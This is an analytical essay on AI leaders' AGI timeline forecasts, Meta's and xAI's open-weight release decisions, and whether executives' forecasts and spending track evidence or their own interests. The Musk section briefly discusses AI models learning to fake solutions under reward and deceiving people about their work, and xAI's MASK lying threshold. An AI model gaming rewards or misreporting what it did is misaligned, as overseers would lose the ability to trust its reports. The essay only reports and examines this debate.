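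The other companies varied. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 but was calling for an industry-wide slowdown by September. Meta announced in August that it would strengthen independent oversight of its releases, according to the business site Inc. Russia. In November, Musk greeted the latest advances by writing "Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Sutskever was therefore right about OpenAI and, by the autumn, Anthropic, but his claim covered all AI companies.

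It is less clear that Sutskever was right about the cause. He expected companies to become afraid when they saw how powerful their systems were, but OpenAI became more careful after the attack on Hugging Face, as any business might after such an accident. Altman attributed the change to the speed of progress, which fits Sutskever's prediction but is also the more flattering explanation for OpenAI.

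Sutskever also thought that everyone would come to want AI that cares about sentient life, and that the industry was wrong to fixate on AI that improves itself. Self-improvement was still part of Anthropic's case to investors in late 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, did say in October 2026 that people must make sure AI really cares about them, but he doesn't run an AI company.

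### What the benchmark gains of 2026 show

Models made large gains on tests in the year after the second Patel interview. These gains don't refute Sutskever, because he expected improvement to continue and high test scores are part of his diagnosis, which compares models to a student who wins contests after 10,000 hours of practice. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, called AI's abilities "spiky", with superhuman mathematics alongside weak common sense (NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*). This is close to Sutskever's description, but Turner thought superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away.

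New mathematics is harder for Sutskever to explain, since nobody can practise on the solution to an unsolved problem. Turner said that OpenAI's internal models had solved several problems that had been open for decades. In November an Anthropic employee presented a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took this to show that machines were overtaking the best human experts. According to Inc. Russia, mathematicians hadn't yet fully accepted the proof. Even if they do, it will be evidence of generalisation within mathematics, but Sutskever's complaint was that success in one field doesn't carry over to others.

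GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are probably the best evidence against Sutskever's view, because they compare fairly directly how fast a model and a person learn an unfamiliar game. But a new employee, unlike someone learning a game, has to keep learning for months, often without a score.

Sutskever's claim that a hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform everything remains untested. Someone would have to train two models by the same method, one with a hundred times the other's resources, and compare them. New models usually differ from old ones in both method and size, so a higher score doesn't show which change was responsible. If it was the method, he was right that research matters, even though his rivals did it. He would be proved wrong if a system built by present methods could start a job knowing little and learn it as quickly as a person. If that system arrived before late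 2030, it would also be earlier than the range he forecast.

### The missing years

机器之心 noted in August 2026 that Safe Superintelligence had published no research. Because there are also so few recordings of Sutskever, nobody can tell when he began to see generalisation as the main obstacle. Something he learned at OpenAI may have convinced him, or he may have changed his emphasis after moving to a company with less compute. He gave a date only for his change of view on gradual release.

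The vote to remove Altman also took place between the Patel interviews. In March 2023 Patel asked Sutskever what he believed that even most people at OpenAI would find far-fetched. Sutskever answered that people there had come to "see eye to eye on all these questions". Less than eight months later he was one of the board members who dismissed Altman. His answer may have been truthful, because he and Patel were talking about AI rather than how to run the company, but nobody could have guessed from it that a split was coming.

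In the 2025 interview Patel asked about Safe Superintelligence's co-founder and former chief executive, who had left for Meta, rather than about the vote. He asked whether anyone would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever said that Meta had offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he had refused but his co-founder "in some sense said yes". He didn't mention breakthroughs in that answer, though earlier he had said the company had made "quite good progress" over the past year.

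Globes describes the dispute with Altman as one between safety and profit. If that is accurate, Sutskever's vote is better evidence of how dangerous he thought AI was in 2023 than anything he told Patel that year. His own explanation is in his deposition, where lawyers asked him about it under oath.

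## Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's interviews

Zuckerberg and Musk both said in public when they would publish their companies' model weights, and both had the power to make it happen. Readers can check release records to see whether and when the companies published them. Forecasts of AGI are harder to check because people can argue for years about whether they came true.

### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

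Meta released its first Llama model only to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. "It did leave the building," Zuckerberg said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview lasting 2 hours 47 minutes and dated June 8, 2023 (Fridman, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg*).

Zuckerberg was pleased that outside programmers had since rewritten Llama to run on a laptop, and that Meta saved money by using their more efficient version. Openness also helped him recruit, because leading researchers want to share their work, and he thought more people looking at a system would find more of its flaws. Fridman asked whether building AGI might make him the most powerful man in the world, and whether the power would corrupt him. Zuckerberg said the world wouldn't be well served if only a few organisations had the technology, which was one reason to publish it.

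Zuckerberg limited this argument to the models that existed at the time. The largest Llama had 65 billion parameters, and he understood that the best models from OpenAI and Google had about ten times as many. He also saw a good argument for publishing something close to superintelligence, but had "not decided on that yet".

He also wanted policymakers to distinguish intelligence from autonomy. He said that the human neocortex does the thinking but serves an older, simpler part of the brain, while a virus does great harm without any intelligence. He would therefore regulate a system's freedom to act more carefully than its ability to think. This distinction is awkward for someone who publishes model weights, because anyone who downloads an intelligent model can turn it into an autonomous agent.

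Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). According to Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg consulted people on every side of the question, then made the decision himself. LeCun remembered him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

### Two conditions for stopping

*Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3* (Zuckerberg and Patel, 2024) dates Zuckerberg's interview to 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models. Zuckerberg told Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, that he hadn't committed to releasing everything. He said Meta wouldn't publish a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and it felt that publishing would be irresponsible.

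Patel asked for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg said it mattered whether Meta could mitigate a model's bad behaviour, not which behaviour it showed. Patel pointed out that Meta's main mitigation was fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, which anyone with the weights can undo. "That's true," Zuckerberg said. He then argued that concentrated AI might be as dangerous as widespread AI. Someone who travelled back a year or two with knowledge of the security holes found since could break into almost any system, he said, and a much stronger AI might have a similar advantage. If everyone had good AI, they could strengthen their defences together.

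Patel asked whether that would work against a biological weapon. Zuckerberg didn't claim it would, but suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. He also said a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI to counter him. This was the weakest part of his case, because companies can patch the world's software much faster than anyone can vaccinate its population.

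His second condition was that giving models away had to help Meta commercially. Patel asked whether he would release a model that cost $10 billion to develop, assuming it was safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps over a hundred billion, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10 per cent more cheaply. It had already saved billions by publishing its server designs, because suppliers standardised on them and prices fell. But if the model became "more of the product itself", he said, the decision would be trickier, because Meta might be turning its own product into a commodity.

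Patel said he wished Meta would write down its safety limits in advance, as other companies had. Zuckerberg called that a fair point about existential risk, though he was more concerned with people using models for fraud or violence. In February 2025, Meta published a framework setting such limits, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Zuckerberg also told Patel that people in the time of the Roman emperor Augustus thought of peace as the interval before the next attack and couldn't imagine an economy that made war unnecessary. Many investors, he said, assumed open source was a temporary stage before Meta made its models proprietary. He thought they showed a similar lack of imagination, but two years later Meta had a proprietary model.

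### From Llama to Muse

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an open letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* (Shibu, 2024) reports that he gave his experience of building services on Apple's closed platform as a "major reason" for his policy. He had also complained to Patel that Apple sometimes refused to let Meta launch a feature. In the letter he also answered people who wanted to keep American models from China. Hasnain's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* quotes his argument that closing the models wouldn't work, because China is good at espionage and a thief can carry a model out on a thumb drive.

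By January 2025 Zuckerberg was more ambitious. He told investors, in a remark Willison recorded, that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones and that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead".

Mark Zuckerberg returned to Patel's show in April 2025, just after the first Llama 4 models came out. Patel asked whether Meta could stop building its own models now that other good open ones existed. Zuckerberg doubted that the others would stay open if Meta stopped. He said that Android had started as open source and become more and more closed, and that some of Meta's rivals might be publishing models only to compete with Llama. He also defended the Llama licence, which required any company with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission. Meta had spent billions on training, and he wanted to talk to Microsoft, Amazon or Google before they resold the models.

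Three months later, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On the earnings call that day, he said his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything. He said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and he also mentioned safety.

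Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026, private. On 10 August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay again explaining why he favours open source. Critics called the essay fantastical, according to Fortune (2026).

Some commentators had expected the closed model. Siegler quoted the July 2025 passage and added, "Bye bye open source." Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, was more cautious, writing that Meta might be preparing to scale back open-sourcing. The most cynical explanation had appeared earlier, in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), which mentioned doubters who believed Meta gave its models away because it had come late to AI and wanted to break up the field. Transformer's *Does Zuck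 believe in superintelligence?* was scathing about Zuckerberg's vision and Meta's trouble hiring researchers, but agreed with him that superintelligence would require care about what to publish.

On balance, Zuckerberg applied a condition he had already stated rather than reversing himself. He had said in both 2023 and 2024 that Meta might not publish everything, and Muse Glimmer fits a policy of deciding model by model. But he seems to have applied the commercial condition more than the safety one. His 2025 statement mentioned safety only in general terms and named no ability that Meta couldn't mitigate, while his worry about helping competitors was close to what he had told Patel about the model becoming the product.

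Zuckerberg's argument changed. In 2024 he told Patel that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else's, and that good open models were probably the best defence. That reasoning applies most strongly to a company's best model. If he still believed it in April 2026, he must have thought Muse Spark was either too dangerous to publish or too valuable to give away.

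### Who writes Meta's code

Zuckerberg rarely gives dates for AGI. In 2023, when Fridman asked which year superintelligence would arrive, he called any answer "pure speculation". He said the next breakthrough might come soon or take five, ten or fifteen years, and guessed that it would be slower than enthusiasts expected. He also said that companies and stock markets were already more intelligent than any one person. In April 2025 he told Patel that the idea of an intelligence explosion was "pretty compelling", but he doubted it would be fast, because building data centres and getting permits and electricity take time.

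Zuckerberg was more specific about programming. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months (between April and October 2026) AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta. This forecast was much narrower than the episode's title, "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months". Zuckerberg was talking about Meta's work on agents for coding and AI research, whose purpose was to advance Llama. He also set a high standard for quality, describing a system that could take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team".

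In July 2026, fifteen months into the forecast period, Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This suggests that the part of his forecast about quality was too optimistic. It doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the latest date was three months away and a model can write most of the code while remaining a disappointing agent. The part about quantity is hard to judge because Meta replaced Llama just as the forecast period began.

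Zuckerberg had given Patel a reason to expect less from better coding agents. An earlier project at Meta had tried to automate experiments on its advertising system, but the engineers already had more good ideas than they could test, because each experiment needed hundreds of thousands or millions of users to give a reliable result. An AI that suggested more experiments would add nothing until its ideas were better than the best ones people were already testing.

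### Musk's "next year"

Musk forecasts far more often than Zuckerberg. His two main thresholds are AI smarter than any one human and AI smarter than all humans together.

| Occasion | Smarter than any human | Smarter than all humans together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, July 2020 | Within five years: by July 2025 | – | Missed |
| xAI launch, July 2023 | Five or six years: 2028 or 2029 | – | Not yet due |
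| Post on X, March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 | First date missed |
| Nicolai Tangen, April 2024 | Within two years: by April 2026 | – | Probably missed |
| Joe Rogan, February 2025 | One or two years: 2026 or 2027 | 2029 or 2030 | First date disputed |
| Davos, January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | First date disputed |
| Patel, February 2026 | – | Five or six years: 2031 or 2032 | Not yet due |

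The best evidence against the forecasts for 2025 is that Musk himself, at Davos in January 2026, still expected AI to pass the smartest human later that year. In November 2026, according to Mint, he said that superintelligence had arrived. If he is right, his forecasts to Rogan and at Davos came true, but the ones for 2025 were still wrong.

From the spring of 2024 to the start of 2026, Musk always put the first threshold about a year or two away. He kept the second about five years away, so its date moved from 2029 to 2031 or 2032 in less than two years, almost exactly as the imaginary Speaker B's did. His wording varied, however. In Patel's *Elon Musk* episode, he predicted that AI would exceed "the sum of all human intelligence", and he compared the two by how much power silicon and biology would use. With enough chips, AI might pass that test even if no single system could outthink humanity.

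Musk also told Patel that he'd be surprised if nobody had solved "digital human emulation" by the end of 2026, meaning AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer. This is a lower bar than matching the smartest human, and it resembles the remote worker that other companies are trying to build. Musk's example of an early use was handing over a whole customer service department without changing the firm's software, so whether firms can do this would be a good test. He didn't say how reliable the system would have to be.

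Musk's hardware forecasts are easier to check because he gives quantities. He predicted that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing capacity into orbit every year than the total then on Earth, at a rate of a few hundred gigawatts a year. He assumed 100 kilowatts per ton, so 100 gigawatts would weigh a million tons. Patel calculated that this would take about 10,000 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or more than one an hour. Musk replied that airlines manage more flights than that, and that 20 or 30 ships might be enough. Historians can check progress before 2031, because the number of launches would have to rise enormously first. Ma (2026) called these forecasts some of his "signature bold predictions".

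Musk made an equally bold prediction in January 2026, on a show that The Singju Post describes as a three-hour conversation. He said robots would outnumber surgeons in about three years (Fortune, 2026), which means around early 2029.

### The pause and the founding of xAI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada thirteen days earlier, and he announced the company in July.

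At xAI's launch, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but he didn't pause his own AI work. Critics suspected that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, and a pause would certainly have helped a company with no model. But Musk had been warning about AI for years before he had anything to gain from the letter, so he may well have signed it even without that motive.

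Musk's stated odds of disaster changed little while xAI grew. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 per cent, and in February 2025 he told Rogan it was 20 per cent. A year later he gave Patel no figure and said he wasn't sure that AI was the main risk he worried about. But he said it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control once there was a million times more silicon than biological intelligence. When Patel said this made him in some sense a doomer, Musk answered that he was trying to be realistic. He distinguishes losing control from extinction, so he can expect the first and still give humanity good odds of survival.

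### When xAI published Grok

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, partly for keeping its technology closed. Eleven days later he promised to publish the weights of Grok, xAI's model.

| Model | What Musk promised | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | In March 2024, "this week" | 17 March 2024, on time |
| Grok 2 | In February 2025, once Grok 3 was stable, probably in a few months | August 2025, as Grok 2.5 |
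| Grok 3 | In August 2025, in about six months: February 2026 | Unconfirmed |

Musk said that xAI would publish each model when its successor was fully ready. In practice the gap was longer, because xAI was already offering Grok 4 when it published the Grok 2.5 weights. Researchers could still learn from the old model, but competitors gained little from it. Zuckerberg had taken a larger commercial risk by publishing the first two Llama 3 models on the day Meta launched them.

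### Truth-seeking and safety at xAI

Musk's plan for making AI safe has barely changed since April 2023, when he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of it. He gave Patel a longer version, arguing that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe. A curious AI, he said, would want intelligence to spread and to see what becomes of humanity. It would also have to value truth, because a deluded mind can't discover new physics.

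Patel raised several objections to the argument. He said that people try to understand the universe too, but they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people had at least set up protected zones for them. Patel then cited scientists who had done excellent physics for the Nazis and the Soviet Union as evidence that being truthful about physics doesn't make someone good. Musk said they had been stuck in systems they couldn't escape. When Musk argued that humans are more interesting than rocks, Patel answered that an AI might turn them into something even more interesting. Musk thought that if the AI eliminated humanity, it would gain very few extra robots and lose a great deal of information.

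That last reply is Musk's best, but it gives an AI a reason to keep some humans around, not a reason to treat them well. He also admitted that "these things are only probabilities" and that Grok might not keep to its mission at all.

Musk thought the greatest danger was training an AI to say things it doesn't believe, which might make it "go insane". Patel pointed out that an AI can learn to lie without any political pressure. If its training rewards it for solving problems, it may find a way to fake the solution. Musk said that reality was the best test, since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that a model could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk proposed building "debuggers" that trace a bad decision to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. When Patel asked what he was waiting for before greatly expanding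 that research, Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, then explained why he preferred the word "engineer" to "researcher", and never said how many of those people worked on the problem.

xAI's published safety record is thinner than his remarks would suggest. The company issued a draft risk framework in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it took six. It released Grok 4 that July and published the model card about six weeks later. The August framework allowed xAI to release a model provided that it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. The test is designed to provoke lies, so a rate above zero is no surprise, but half is a very loose limit for a company whose founder says an AI must never be made to lie. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon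 Musk*, went through the interview point by point and noted that people were also discussing safety at xAI "or the lack thereof".

A few months after the interview, Musk testified in his suit against OpenAI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he said he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety, so much that his brother called it a buzzkill. He argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. His warning in court was much stronger than the one he had given Patel.

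OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. He also hinted that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading such material doesn't make a person racist or sexist. By then, Grok had posted racist messages and generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Axios noted that nobody had yet raised this in court.

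Savitt asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk said OpenAI couldn't be safe because it was seeking a profit. Savitt also asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document that reports a model's safety tests. Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", though his own company publishes the same kind of document and calls it a model card.

Musk also acknowledged in court that xAI is a for-profit company. He didn't have to elaborate, because SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was preparing to sell shares. He had been less guarded in his February interview with Patel, where he mocked his competitors as "revenue maximizing corporations" that call themselves labs and said that a company with a working digital human would have access to trillions of dollars of revenue.

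## Whether the forecasts follow the evidence or the speakers' interests

Almost every leader had a financial stake in his forecasts. A leader could sincerely predict an early date and also profit from it, so the stake doesn't make the forecasts false. The useful cases are those in which belief and interest would have led the speaker to do different things. A company's spending seems a good place to look, because a speaker loses little by making a wrong forecast but could be ruined by building a data centre that goes unused.

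### The computers Amodei didn't buy

In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that two of his positions were inconsistent. Amodei had a hunch that the "country of geniuses" would arrive in one to three years, but two months earlier he had stressed in a DealBook interview that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel said that a machine that could do everything a Nobel laureate does would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected one soon should want the biggest data centre they could get.

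Amodei answered by citing his company's revenue, which had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it from $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to decide in advance how much compute to order. A buyer who expected that growth would commit to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save him from bankruptcy. That would be a fairly small shortfall, since revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the growth came a year late.

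Amodei was fairly sure of the technology and much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after genius-level AI, or as many as five years after. Patel objected that real AI geniuses wouldn't have to wait for cautious customers, because they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei asked whether a company would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion, and Patel said it would "if your competitor is buying a trillion."

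The disagreement is easier to judge with numbers. Let K be what the company would still be worth if it bought modestly and the demand came late. Let G be the extra value it would gain from a large purchase if the demand came on time. Assume that a large purchase bankrupts the company if the demand is late. If p is the chance that the demand comes on time, the large purchase is better when:

p × G > (1 − p) × K, or p > K ÷ (G + K)

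If K is $700 billion and G is $300 billion (both invented values), the company should make the large purchase only if it is more than 70 per cent sure of the demand. The demand will come on time only if the geniuses arrive and customers start paying quickly. If the chance of quick payment is 60 per cent, even someone who is certain that the geniuses will arrive is only 60 per cent sure of the demand, and should buy modestly.

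Patel's point about competitors lowers the threshold. If a company that buys less loses its market to one that buys more, G might be $1,400 billion and the threshold 33 per cent. Amodei gave about even odds for one to three years, which makes p 30 per cent, just short of that threshold. He would buy if he were slightly more confident or more afraid of his rivals.

Modest spending therefore doesn't show that Amodei privately expects AGI later than he says. Nor does it show that he is sincere, because someone who thought AGI was 15 years away would also have spent modestly. Patel concluded, more mildly, that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of revenue were ten years away. Amodei replied, "That's just not my view," and predicted that the industry would be earning trillions before 2030, a prediction historians can check.

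He also pointed out that the industry was buying on the scale Patel had in mind. By his rough figures, it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and would build about 300 in 2029. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, which comes to $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year for the 2029 figure. He suspected that some of the other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. If he was right, those companies' spending is weak evidence of what they believe.

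Anthropic's revenue has since grown faster than the curve he wouldn't bet on. Its annual rate was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Ghaffary and Forgash (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*. Growth of exactly tenfold a year would have taken it to:

10 × 10^(10/12) ≈ $68 billion

Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. In November he told investors at JPMorgan, as he had told Patel, that if you buy too much compute you can "financially overextend yourself", and if you buy too little you can't serve your customers. By then Anthropic had commitments of nearly $901 billion, mostly for computing power and chips, but only about $71 billion fell due in the year to September 2027, less than its customers were already paying. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), citing the Wall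 Street Journal, gives a figure of $475 billion, which covers only data centre agreements over the next decade. Either way, the company's orders seem to have grown with its revenue rather than its forecasts.

Amodei told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for Anthropic's third quarter. By Amodei's account, that margin would mean Anthropic had underestimated demand and bought too little computing capacity.

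Musk's spending is just as hard to interpret. Big Technology's *Elon Musk Sold Investors The Future. Now SpaceX Has To Build It* (2026) reports that xAI's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which fits his forecast that AI will surpass all of humanity in five or six years. But SpaceX also agreed to rent compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and a company that thought the race was nearly over would presumably keep its compute for itself. Musk said that the lease ran for only 180 days, at SpaceX's request, and that he would take the capacity back if he ran short (NDTV's *Did SpaceX Lower Its Valuation Ahead Of IPO?* (2026)). Zuckerberg has spent on a similar scale while doubting that an intelligence explosion would be fast, and Meta can use its chips for advertising if he is wrong about AI.

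### Moving dates and funding rounds

If the forecasts follow the speakers' interests, the predicted dates should get earlier when a company is about to raise money, whereas if they follow the evidence, the dates should change after technical results. The table compares six pairs of statements from the earlier sections.

| Speaker and period | Implied arrival date | Money | Technical news |
|---|---|---|---|
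| Amodei, November 2024 to March 2025 | Later: 2026–27 to 2027–29 | Anthropic valued at $61 billion in 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model |
| Amodei, March 2025 to February 2026 | Unchanged: 2027–29 | Funding round at $300 billion under way in December | Better coding models |
| Altman, November 2024 to June 2025 | Later: 2027–33 to 2035–45 | Share sale at about $500 billion in October 2025 | Models trained to reason |
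| Altman, September 2025 to July 2026 | Earlier: 2030 to "very close" | Confidential filing in June 2026 | GPT-5.6 |
| Hassabis, January to October 2026 | Earlier by one to four years | $2.1 billion for Isomorphic in May | Better agents, GPT-6 Astra |
| Musk, April 2024 to January 2026 | Later: April 2026 to the end of 2026 or 2027 | xAI's merger with SpaceX in February 2026 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 |

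Three forecast dates moved later, two moved earlier and one stayed the same. If each change were a coin toss, two or fewer of the five would be towards an earlier date half the time, so the table isn't enough to distinguish salesmanship from chance. Even five moves towards an earlier date, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times, would be weak evidence of salesmanship, because the speakers read the same news and listen to one another. Altman's rows are the weakest evidence, because he was describing different things each time.

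Funding rounds are also too frequent to be a good marker. Anthropic was valued at $61 billion when Amodei spoke for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). That December, a round at a $300 billion valuation was under way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and in May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation near $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). During the same period, OpenAI held a share sale at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. If a company raises money every eight months, a sceptic who counts any round within three months before or after an interview will find one for 75 per cent of interviews chosen at random (6 ÷ 8).

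Investors also tend to pay more after a company releases a strong model, and that release gives its chief executive an honest reason to shorten his forecast.

Some of the rows are still informative. Musk moved his date later just before a merger and a share sale, and Amodei moved his later in early 2025, when Anthropic was small and needed investors. Neither change would have helped a sales pitch. Altman's "very close" does suit one, because he said it on a podcast for investors about seven weeks after OpenAI's filing. But a promoter wouldn't need to change his date, because he could say "a couple of years" every time, as Musk more or less has.

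### Forecasters with less to gain

Forecasters who don't sell AI provide another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median chance of 80 per cent that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expects it in 2047.

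Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expected AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, their central date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads a small research group called the AI Futures Project. In November 2025 his forecast was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. METR, the organisation that measures this, had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so the newer estimate points to earlier dates.

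Amodei's forecast of 2027 to 2029 is more than 20 years earlier than the date given by FRI's median expert. That gap shouldn't all be attributed to his shares, because FRI's AGI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. On Metaculus, similar crowds of forecasters gave dates four years apart for two versions of the question, which gives a rough idea of how much a definition can matter. The harder version requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

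Selection explains some of the rest. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to build it, as Legg did, so the heads of AI companies would give earlier dates than most experts even if they had no financial interest in doing so. AI Futures helps to separate the two explanations. Its members also chose the subject because they thought AGI might be near, but they have no AI product to promote, and they still expect AGI within a few years, as Amodei does. FRI has no AI product either, but its dates are about two decades later than those of AI Futures, a much bigger gap than the one between AI Futures and the companies.

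AI Futures is an imperfect control because Kokotajlo's reputation is tied to short timelines. FRI's panel isn't a neutral standard either, since FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The proper test would be to ask company leaders and outsiders the same question, with the same definition, on the same day. Hosts could do this quite easily by reading out Metaculus's wording.

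People made poor predictions about AI long before anyone could buy shares in AI companies. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed. DeepMind's "20-year project" of 2010 was in the middle of this range, which makes its founders' foresight less impressive. The leaders now mostly give horizons of under ten years, which departs from the earlier pattern. But expertise did not visibly help earlier forecasters, which should lower confidence in FRI's experts as well as in Amodei.

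### Warnings that cost something

It can be hard to tell whether a statement hurts or helps the speaker. In May 2025, Amodei warned Axios that half of all entry-level office jobs might disappear and that unemployment could rise to 10–20 per cent. He told Big Technology that summer that he wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. The warning could hurt Anthropic politically, because voters who fear for their jobs may demand taxes and regulation. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and an employer who hears that a model could replace half his junior staff may want to buy it.

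Critics see self-interest even in calls to slow down, which seem more costly for a company to make. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to pause. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, thought this "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. After Amodei's September essay, Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues reported in *Growth-slowdown dynamics* that several investors also expected Anthropic to keep growing through a slowdown, since it earns most of its revenue by selling Claude to businesses. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, went further and accused the company of using fear to turn the rules against open-weight competitors.

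These objections show that a slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than it appears to. They don't show that Amodei is insincere, because people often believe in policies that suit them. Safety is also part of the company's sales pitch. According to Gomez in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, Amodei told investors that Anthropic had "deliberately" chosen business customers because that market fit its focus on safety. His warnings can also attract customers, so they are weak evidence that he is afraid.

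Actions are harder than forecasts to attribute to self-interest. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards, and would move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work (Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). thezvi had understood the company's October filing to mean that it wouldn't slow down alone. Six weeks' share of the $71 billion due that year is about $8 billion, but the delay probably costs much less because the company can use the chips for customers or other research in the meantime.

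The delay may also do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position. Deutscher reports that a few hours after the announcement, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next model. And Amodei made his announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it couldn't reduce what the company raised from the sale. Even so, the delay is stronger evidence than any probability of catastrophe he has given, because the company gives something up whether or not anyone believes him.

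Among the other leaders, Zuckerberg probably provides the best example of a statement against the speaker's interests. He reportedly told his staff in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This weakened the case for Meta's enormous spending, and it is hard to see whom it could have flattered. Hassabis said at Davos that he wanted a slower pace, but only if everyone else slowed down too, so his statement did not commit him to anything.

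### What an executive may say before a share offering

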